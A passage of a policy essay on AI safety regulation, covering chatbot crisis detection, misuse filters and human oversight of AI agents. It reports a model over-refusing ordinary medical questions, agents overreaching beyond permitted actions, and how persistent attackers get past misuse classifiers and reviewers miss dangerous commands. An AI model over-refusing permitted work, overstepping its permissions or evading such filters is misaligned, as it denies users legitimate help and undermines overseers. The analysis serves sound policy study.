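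The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) concerns a petition to coordinate the case with other lawsuits over ChatGPT. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the judge was still appointing lead lawyers for the plaintiffs. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that two months later eight state attorneys general filed suits accusing OpenAI of a range of illegal practices.

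People who prefer liability to mandates can point out that a court can examine the whole record of one death, which no general safety test does. But the Raine case also shows how slow litigation is. A year after the parents sued, the plaintiffs' lawyers were only getting organised, and OpenAI had already replaced its default model.

The defence that a user misused a chatbot may strongly affect a court's verdict, but it should matter less to legislators. Drivers who pumped antilock brakes were misusing them, and the brakes failed to help those drivers. Any designer can foresee that a distressed teenager may keep talking to a chatbot after it suggests a helpline. To measure a safeguard's net effect, a regulator has to count what such users actually do, whether or not the terms of use allow it.

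One disputed death cannot show whether safeguards reduce deaths overall. But if the family is right, the chatbot did more than miss a warning sign, and people with betrayal aversion will judge that more harshly than a missed warning.

### Deaths and injuries

OpenAI's figures and the RAND study measure chatbots' answers, not whether fewer people died or hurt themselves, so neither provides an engineering effect for the offset formula.

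A 65 percent fall in bad answers could reduce harm by far less, because many people who get a bad answer would come to no harm anyway, and others would hurt themselves whatever the chatbot wrote. Suppose that bad answers contribute to a hypothetical 10 percent of serious self-harm among users, and that removing a bad answer always prevents the harm it would have contributed to. Cutting bad answers by 65 percent would then prevent 6.5 percent of the harm, and the break-even offset would be only 7 percent (0.065 / 0.935). This calculation leaves out any good a helpful answer might do, such as persuading someone to call a friend or a doctor.

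Measuring the effect on deaths would be difficult, because death records do not show what a person asked a chatbot. The state laws start on different dates, as the seat belt laws did, but comparing states would not reveal the effect if companies use the same safeguards across the country, because users would get the same product whether or not their state had a law.

A company could instead introduce an improved safeguard for some randomly chosen users a few weeks before the rest, and later ask those who consent how they are doing. It could also work with helplines to count how many people call after a referral. Neither method would measure deaths, but both would come closer than scoring the chatbot's answers. California could have auditors look for this kind of evidence, since the first audits are not due until 2029.

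### Why most flags are wrong

So few users are in crisis that even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who are not. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a very good test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A hypothetical chatbot has 10 million users, of whom 0.1 percent, or 10,000, are in crisis. Its detector flags 80 percent of the people in crisis (its sensitivity) and does not flag 99 percent of everyone else (its specificity).

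- Correct flags: 10,000 × 0.80 = 8,000
- Missed crises: 10,000 − 8,000 = 2,000
- False flags: 9,990,000 × 0.01 = 99,900

About 7 percent of the flags are correct (8,000 of 107,900). Each of the other rows of the table changes one of the detector's two rates.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 8,000 | 499,500 | 1.6% |
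| 80% | 99% | 8,000 | 99,900 | 7% |
| 95% | 99% | 9,500 | 99,900 | 9% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 8,000 | 9,990 | 44% |
| 80% | 99.99% | 8,000 | 999 | 89% |

The share of flags that are correct rises sharply when a detector wrongly flags fewer people, but barely changes when it finds more of the people in crisis. As with automatic braking, a detector that catches more real cases usually raises more false alarms too.

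A second check can raise the share of flags that are correct. Suppose the company passes all 107,900 flagged conversations to a better model, which confirms 90 percent of the real crises and clears 95 percent of the false alarms. That leaves 7,200 correct flags and 4,995 false ones, so 59 percent are correct, but the second model misses another 800 crises. This calculation assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. If both misread song lyrics or a novelist's draft, the improvement will be smaller.

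### What a false flag costs

The first detector produces about 12 false flags for each correct one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If one in 100 correct flags prevents a serious injury, the detector prevents 80 injuries in the example. False flags would cancel this benefit if one in every 1,250 caused an injury of the same kind. Showing a helpline number seems unlikely to do that, but alerting a parent more plausibly could if the parent is violent or the child was writing about abuse at home.

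SB 1119 roughly follows this logic. A child who expresses suicidal thoughts gets a referral. The company must go further only if it finds a "credible and imminent threat", and it can then choose between alerting the parent and offering a direct connection to a helpline. The law prohibits an alert that would put the child at risk of serious harm, but a company will often know too little about the family to judge that risk.

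False flags could still do damage by driving people away, though evidence on this is limited. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without its safety summaries, which suggests that a discreet change in the answer annoys few people. In *SAFETY NUDGES*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that marked problems such as flattery and overconfidence. Over two weeks, the participants found it minimally disruptive. Nearly all became more aware of the risks, but their behaviour did not clearly change. However, they had agreed to try the tool, and its warnings were mostly about the chatbot's conduct. Someone who learns that a program has classed them as suicidal may react quite differently.

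Elangovan and colleagues also cite research showing that people pay less attention to warnings they see often. That may be a bigger danger than users leaving for other chatbots. If 500 of the 10,000 people in crisis moved to a chatbot with no safeguard, the safeguard would prevent about 5 percent fewer injuries, or 76 instead of 80. If everyone had learned to skip the helpline message, it would fail to prevent most of those 80 injuries.

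On these numbers, a legislature can justify requiring chatbots to refer users to a helpline, even before anyone has measured the effect on deaths, because a mistaken referral does little harm. Mandatory alerts to parents need better evidence, including the share of alerts that are correct.

### Objections to the laws

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the technology-policy think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) argues for narrower rules. Ambrose accepts that child suicides show a need for regulation, and wants lawmakers to address conversations about suicidal thoughts, among other things. But Ambrose objects to measures carried over from social media, such as age checks for all users, content restrictions, time limits and bans for minors. Ambrose would have parents mark a device as a child's, so that apps receive a signal and don't need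 to collect more personal data. Nearly 100 state chatbot bills had been introduced by August 2026, and Ambrose warns that a patchwork of state laws would burden companies without protecting children.

This argument is good against some parts of SB 1119 but weak against a crisis protocol. The states' protocols are similar enough that one well-designed system could probably satisfy most of them. California's age rules are closer to Ambrose's proposal than they may look, because companies rely mainly on an age signal from the operating system or app store. The time limits are easier to criticize, because they restrict every child to protect a few, and the only support for them in OpenAI's evidence is that safeguards weaken once a conversation reaches some unspecified length.

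A coalition of business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce made a related complaint in *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), objecting that parts of an April draft covered all "users", including adults. The final law still covers some adults, because a company that does not determine users' ages must apply many of the children's protections to everyone.

McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are seeking wording in these laws that would exempt some of their key products. OpenAI joined the advocacy group Common Sense Media in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots, and SB 1119 builds on that framework, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Companies know their products better than legislators do, so their involvement is useful, but exemptions need particular care.

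SB 243 already excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. A broader exemption for any product sold as a homework helper would miss users like Adam Raine, who, according to the lawsuit, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and hobbies and later wrote about suicidal thoughts. In a hypothetical example, if a law covered chatbots used by 80 percent of people in crisis and cut harm among them by 30 percent, total harm would fall by 24 percent. If a quarter of those people moved to exempt products, the reduction would drop to 18 percent.

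Privacy is the most serious objection to the stronger responses. To detect a crisis, a company has to analyse what people write when they are most vulnerable, and safety summaries retain some of it. In certain cases, such as after a child has died, SB 1119 also requires companies to preserve records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm, for at least three years. Families may need those records to find out what happened, as the argument over the Raine transcripts shows. The law also requires companies to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified. This is fair to the children, but it gives some of them a reason to hide their distress. If a quarter of children in crisis did so, a detector with 80 percent sensitivity would find only 60 percent of all children in crisis.

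Parents may come to rely too much on the alerts, as Viscusi thought some did with child-resistant caps. In the invented example, the absence of a flag lowers the chance that a given user is in crisis from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,000, but the detector still misses 2,000 people. A parent who assumes a child is safe because there was no alert may overlook signs that no software can detect. If alerts prevented 10 percent of serious self-harm among children, an 11 percent rise in risk from less attentive parents would cancel the gain.

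SB 1119 provides an easy way to look for this problem. By 2028, companies must test their safety features with representative groups of parents and children to make sure that people can find and use them. Companies could also ask these parents what share of crises they expect an alert to catch, and change the wording if parents expect it to catch every crisis.

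## Filters against dangerous misuse of AI models

A filter against dangerous misuse has to stop people who want to get past it, such as someone seeking help with a biological, chemical or computer attack, whereas few people in distress try to defeat a chatbot's crisis protocol. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

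### How the filters work

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bases its filters on a written set of rules that it calls a constitution, as its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making tightly restricted chemicals. Anthropic uses the rules to generate artificial examples and trains the filters on them.

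The newer version works in two stages. While Claude writes an answer, a program called a probe, which takes very little compute, uses numerical signals inside the model to score how dangerous the exchange looks. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the question and answer together. The system then combines both scores and stops the answer if the result passes a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long trial in which this filter scored real conversations in the background. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. The second stage therefore cleared about 99 in every 100 exchanges the probe flagged. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, with a fast topic filter followed by a check that takes more compute.

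When a filter flags a request, a company can refuse it or pass it to a weaker model. Anthropic chose the second option for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When one activates, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice of the switch.

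### Error rates and running costs

A filter's miss rate is the share of dangerous requests it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks. As with crisis detectors, moving the threshold lowers one rate but raises the other, so only a better classifier can lower both.

*BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening biological designs, reports how often three Claude models refused requests involving toxins and how often they refused harmless ones. Sonnet 5 refused 83 percent of the toxin requests and 38 percent of the harmless ones. Opus 4.8 refused slightly fewer toxin requests (76 percent) and far fewer harmless ones (7 percent). Haiku 4.5 refused none of either kind. The models made these refusals themselves, without a separate filter, but a regulator would need both rates to judge a filter too, because a system that refuses nearly everything would also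 have a high block rate.

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers cut the success rate of attacks in its tests from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7 percent. Cunningham and colleagues compared that design with three successors, recording a serious gap whenever a tester's method got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons-related questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model would.

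| Design | Computing cost of the filter (older design = 100) | Serious gaps per million test queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. The final design adds only about 1 percent to the cost of running a model, so expense is now a weak objection to requiring such a filter, at least for a company that can build one.

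The gain in protection is less certain. Testers found one serious gap in the final design in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The size of the drop in refusals also depends on which figure is used for the older design. Anthropic reports a drop of 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but in the newer paper the older design refused only 0.073 percent of real queries, which makes the drop about a third. Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05 percent as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, and some of the refused queries may have been dangerous.

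### Who gets the false positives

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it had deliberately made the filters cautious and that they would sometimes block harmless requests. The filters activated in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security.

Some users ran into far more of these blocks than others. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same sets of medical questions in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. Fable 5 refused 17.4 percent of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and 20 percent of questions about published biomedical research. On a test of diagnosing rare diseases, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. None of the other models, two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5, refused more than 0.4 percent on any of these tests.

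The refused questions were not especially hard. Fable 5 failed to answer 258 of the licensing questions correctly, mostly because it refused, and all three other models answered 215 of those correctly. Refusals were most common for inherited metabolic diseases in children and much rarer for autoimmune diseases in adults. Okonkwo and colleagues could not establish that Anthropic's filter caused the refusals. They saw no sign of the transfer of refused questions to Opus 4.8 described in Anthropic's documentation, although they used the programming interface rather than the ordinary app.

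An average over all users can hide a large burden on a small group, as it did with air bags and children. A specialist in metabolic disease might have found the model nearly useless while the typical user noticed no difference.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update on 7 August cut switches to the weaker model on biology queries by about 85 percent in the company's tests. If refusals of licensing questions fell by the same proportion, the refusal rate for those questions would be about 2.6 percent. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session after changes in September, and that some customers had been looking to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. These figures cover only false positives, so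 a regulator would want to know how the miss rate changed over the same period before treating them as pure improvement.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that teams doing legitimate cybersecurity or life sciences work can apply for adjusted safeguards on the current model. This option resembles the off switch for stability control, except that the company decides who may use it. It helps a hospital laboratory more than a student, who may have no institution to vouch for them.

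### Why a 99 percent block rate can mislead

Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of dangerous requests drawn at random. Someone who tries once has a 1 percent chance of getting through. If each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a filter misses 1 percent of dangerous requests and each try is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10 percent after 10 tries, 50 percent after 69 and 95 percent after about 300. Real tries are not independent. Repeating a request that the filter detects may fail every time, while someone who finds a gap can keep using it. A determined person looks for the gap, so the failures that matter are not a random sample of all requests.

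The people who try hardest to get past a filter may also be the most dangerous. In this invented example, 1,000 people ask an AI model for help with an attack. All of them would get help without a filter, and nobody the filter stops goes on to attack.

| Group | People | Tries each | Get through | Chance of an attack if helped | Expected attacks, no filter | Expected attacks, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
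| Curious | 950 | 3 | 28 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.095 | 0.003 |
| Persistent | 45 | 30 | 12 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.012 |
| Expert | 5 | Until they succeed | 5 | 1 in 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 45 | | 0.640 | 0.515 |

The filter stops 99 percent of random requests and more than 95 percent of the people, but it prevents only about 20 percent of the expected attacks. Its break-even offset is 25 percent. Blocking a thousand requests from people who would never have built a weapon prevents no harm, but one successful attack by a capable group could kill thousands.

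A filter can be useful without being unbeatable, because it raises the effort and skill an attack requires. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, testers found one serious gap in Anthropic's final design, and finding it took 30 hours. Methods that get past a filter can also make the model less useful. In one of Anthropic's tests, they cut a model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74 percent to between 32 and 49 percent. If the extra work leads three of the five experts in the example to give up, expected attacks fall to 0.215. The filter then prevents about two-thirds of the harm, and its break-even offset rises to about 200 percent.

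So the filter's value depends mainly on what happens to five people out of 1,000, and we can learn almost nothing about them from the 99 percent block rate. Tests by skilled people with plenty of time are more informative, but also limited. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside their paid testing programme, with substantial effort, found methods that got past an earlier two-stage version on all the test questions. They also expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's ability less.

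Crash records eventually settled whether stability control worked, but attack records are unlikely to do the same for AI filters. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 1,000 and a filter lowers it by a fifth, nobody will be able to detect the difference in a lifetime of data. The benefit could still be large. If the attack would kill 100,000 people, the filter would save an average of 20 lives a year. A government that waited for a measured fall in deaths before requiring a filter would in effect never require one.

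### What the law requires

A law can require a company to have safeguards that reduce a risk, or only to publish a plan for dealing with it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require only a published plan, while the European Union requires more.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Code lists filters on a model's inputs and outputs as one possible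 measure. Under the Code, safeguards should also withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, but there is no minimum block rate.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A company that promises a filter and then removes it without changing its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes its reasons, so the law does not guarantee that any particular model will have a filter.

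The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced that ban with duties similar to California's. New York's duties take effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Legal status | Duty to have a plan | Duty to have safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | The Act binds; the Code is one way to comply | Yes, under the Code | Yes, but with no set block rate |
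| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, and the company must publish and follow it | Only those the company's plan promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Yes, similar to California's | Only those the company's plan promises |
| US pre-release access | Voluntary | No | No |

The federal government can stop the release of an AI model, but no published standard defines what filter would be good enough. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June executive order that asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet soon after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out, the government used an export control directive to suspend all access to it, according to *Anthropic Releases Claude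 Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* (Enterprise AI World). Public API access returned on 1 July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the order to require testing for cyber and biological risks, according to *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026).

As with chatbots' crisis protocols, requiring companies to publish a plan adds little where they already have one, and Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Such a requirement mainly makes it harder for companies to drop a safeguard quietly when competition gets tougher. Requiring the safeguards themselves can do more, but a fixed list of test questions would be a poor way to enforce this, because developers could train their filters on the list and attackers would use other questions. It would be better to require new tests by independent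 experts with a set number of hours, and reporting of false positive rates for groups such as doctors and security researchers.

### Models that anyone can download

A company can filter only requests that pass through its computers. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, for anyone to download. The person who runs such a model on their own hardware decides whether to use a filter.

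Downloadable models limit what a mandate on hosted models can achieve. Suppose that unfiltered help from the best hosted model would lead to ten attacks, and a filter blocks eight of the attackers. All eight turn to a downloadable model that is 40 percent as useful to them, so about three succeed. Total attacks fall from ten to about five, a reduction of about half instead of 80 percent. If the downloadable model becomes as useful as the hosted one, the filter prevents no attacks.

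In that case, the filter's benefit is the time it provides before downloadable models catch up. Those months are valuable if software companies use them to fix security holes, or if firms that make DNA to order use them to improve their checks on customers. If nobody uses the time, the filter only postpones the harm.

A biologist who is tired of refusals may also switch to another model, and the company hosting the filtered model then loses a customer without anyone becoming safer. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to loosen their filters, regardless of how that affects the share of dangerous requests the filters miss.

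Governments could extend the duty to downloadable models, which the EU's rules on systemic risk already cover. But the duty would have to concern the model itself. Developers could meet it by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, for example, or by letting outside experts test the model before release. Developers cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied the way carmakers recalled vehicles with faulty air bags, so testing before release is more important than it is for a hosted model, whose owner can tighten the filter overnight.

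### Whether better filters lead to more dangerous models

An AI developer may respond to a better filter by releasing a more dangerous model, much as drivers may respond to a safer car by driving faster. The economist Philip Trammell has modelled how developers respond to safety work in general, with an extreme result.

In his model, a developer takes the amount of safety work S as given and chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls as the system becomes more capable and rises with more safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets a benefit of C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The developer therefore maximises:

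e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The developer's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. When k is zero, C/S is always 1, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe stays at about 37 percent regardless of how much safety work is done. When k is positive, more safety work can increase the risk. If S is no greater than k, the developer deploys nothing and there is no risk. Once S exceeds k, deployment becomes worthwhile, and the developer adds enough capability to raise the risk despite the extra safety work.

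That result assumes that more capability always brings more benefit. Trammell also considers a developer who gains nothing from capability beyond some limit. The table uses k = 1 and a limit of C = 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability deployed (C) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 3 | 83% |

Safety work increases the danger until the developer reaches the limit of what it can build, then reduces it. Whether a better filter helps therefore depends on whether fear of misuse is holding the developer back. If companies are already releasing the most capable models they can build, they can't offset the filter by releasing more capable ones, so it makes people safer. Critics of the model made this point, and Trammell accepted that developers were probably showing little restraint at the time. He expected this to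 change as systems became more dangerous, and did not claim to know how large the offsetting effect would be for AI.

### Anthropic's restraint in 2026

Anthropic's decisions in 2026 suggest that at least one developer was holding back models until its safeguards improved. In April it gave the first model in its most capable class, "Mythos," only to selected cybersecurity defenders and suppliers of critical software. It said it hoped to release such models generally once its safeguards were strong enough. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) quotes the company's Dianne Na Penn saying the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in its safety guardrails.

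The reverse happened in the autumn. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's statement that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The six-week delay in the headline is a separate measure. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that it applies to training, and Amodei attributed it to security and alignment work in general.

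These decisions fit the part of Trammell's model in which the developer holds back. Better filters made one release possible, and inadequate filters prevented others. If Anthropic's filters improve, the public will get a more capable model sooner. But this does not show that the total danger will rise. Anthropic says it is waiting for a filter that matches the new model's abilities, which is a stricter standard than releasing after any improvement.

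The offset formula gives a rough test of whether the filter is good enough. If the filter prevents 20 percent of the harm, as in the table of 1,000 people, a new model that is more than 25 percent more dangerous than the old, unfiltered one would leave people worse off. If it prevents two-thirds, the new model could be almost three times as dangerous. A company that relied on the 99 percent block rate would conclude that it could safely release a model up to 100 times as dangerous. Misreading the average therefore does more harm when the company also uses it to decide what to release next.

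A pause by one company may also fail if its rivals carry on. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) says that models of international technology races, such as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's, show how competition can encourage risky deployment and too little investment in safety. In a race, a better filter may reduce the risk from each AI model but also make a company more willing to release one before a competitor does.

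In a game run by Fernández Domingos and Han, more than 300 participants, matched in pairs, repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often they chose the unsafe option, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Participants chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and playing a game is very different from running an AI company, so this is suggestive evidence at most.

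Participants were also more likely to switch to the safe option after their opponent had chosen it, which points to a possible benefit of restraint. Amodei (2026) makes a similar argument about companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that rivals often copy a responsible practice once job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. But he runs the company whose strategy he is defending, and a rival that is far behind may see a pause mainly as a chance to catch up.

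A mandate could reduce that temptation by holding every company in its jurisdiction to the same standard. Amodei proposes blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Such a rule would address developer compensation directly, because a more dangerous model would need a better filter. It would also impose on Anthropic's competitors a cost that Anthropic says it already bears, so legislators should not let the company define the standard. A rule that only required every model to have a filter would be easier to pass and enforce, but a company could comply with a weak filter and cite that compliance to justify releasing a stronger model.

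## Human reviewers and automated monitors of AI systems

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps by running commands or editing files, and they can make mistakes, such as deleting the wrong database, even when the user is honest. Misuse filters do little against such mistakes, so companies rely on people or other AI models to monitor the agents and catch them. The European Union has adopted a requirement for human oversight of some AI systems, but it does not apply yet.

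### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy.

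The provider must also enable these people to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act mentions no other cognitive bias, and they found no explanation for this in its legislative history. They also argue that the way the Act divides responsibility does not match the causes of the bias. The provider has to enable awareness, but the organisation using the system sets each reviewer's caseload and pace, and a reviewer who is tired after a long shift can accept a wrong suggestion despite knowing about the bias.

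The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These include some of the uses in which a false match does the most harm.

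Like the American chatbot laws, Article 14 sets no minimum level of performance. A provider does not have to show that reviewers catch any particular share of the system's errors.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The law firm Cobalt explains that the technical standards, the assessment system and the Commission's guidelines were not ready. Regulators therefore have another year or more to work out what effective oversight means in practice.

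### Reviewers who approve almost everything

Researchers distinguish automation bias, in which a person follows a machine's wrong suggestion, from complacency, in which the person stops checking. A loan officer who studies an application and then defers to the software's mistaken score shows automation bias. One who approves the software's decisions without opening the files is complacent.

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight that such policies require. He argued that the policies can also do harm, because they make it look acceptable to use a flawed algorithm and shift the blame for its errors to front-line staff. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. Johannes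 Walter, a researcher at the economics institute ZEW, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

Green's objection fits the offset formula. If reviewers catch 20 percent of an algorithm's harmful errors, the break-even offset is 25 percent. An agency that uses the algorithm for 50 percent more cases because a person is checking it would have 20 percent more harmful errors (0.80 × 1.50 = 1.20), minus the mistakes its staff would have made in the extra cases. Green's objection is therefore strongest where reviewers catch few errors.

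Human reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands in one large experiment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code, a programming agent that asks the user's permission before it runs a command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

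The testers were working on a practice project, so they had less to lose than a developer with real code, and Anthropic was arguing for dropping the permission requests. But its usage data support the same conclusion. Users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is partly justified. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which is a more telling comparison. They may reject plans for reasons other than danger, but they evidently read them.

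Reviewers did better in a smaller randomised experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 34 participants approved or refused an agent's actions one at a time. They approved 96 of the 238 actions that overreached and stopped the other 60 percent, more than four times the share in Anthropic's test. Each participant saw seven such actions, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one, and people probably stay more alert when trouble turns up regularly. A reviewer's catch rate in a test full of errors may therefore be a poor guide to their catch rate at work, where errors are rare.

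Some participants in the same experiment wrote permission rules in advance, which might have spared them the repeated requests. Among the first 94 participants, the share of overreach blocked was 25 percentage points lower for those who wrote rules than for those who judged each action (95 percent interval, 10 to 40 points).

Many users turn off the review of an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble between agents and users' files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users choose this setting, called "YOLO mode", because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not tell users enough to decide. A short command that runs an installation script may look routine, but the script could do anything. Anthropic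 reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Users who bypass these checks resemble the parents who left child-resistant caps off because they were a nuisance, and a law that required more requests would probably lead more users to do so.

### Why more review can be less safe

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. Each request for review uses some of it, so a system that requests review of everything can be less safe than one that requests it rarely.

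Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session, and the reviewer stops 17 percent of dangerous ones among the first 50 requests and 5 percent after that. If the agent asks about every action, the reviewer stops an average of 8 percent of the dangerous ones ((50 × 17 + 150 × 5) / 200). Now suppose software picks out the 20 riskiest actions, which include 90 percent of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer sees only those 20. The reviewer then stops 15 percent of the dangerous actions (0.90 × 17) while reviewing a tenth as many requests. Asking about every action would be safer only if the software missed more than half of the dangerous ones.

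Both results are poor, so raising the 17 percent matters at least as much. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests stronger warnings or a second confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. It also cautions against reading a long run of approvals as growing trust, since the approvals could also come from habit or fatigue.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that employers rotate reviewers between tasks and regularly have them do the work without AI. It also proposes that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. Employers could also track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, because a reviewer who no longer asks questions has probably stopped reviewing.

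Some evidence suggests that experienced users change how they supervise rather than stop supervising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that these users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. That may be a sensible use of attention, but it works only for harm that builds up over several steps, since an interruption comes too late to stop a single command that erases a disk.

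### Doctors who work with AI

Reliance on AI may also weaken the skill that oversight depends on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. It compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

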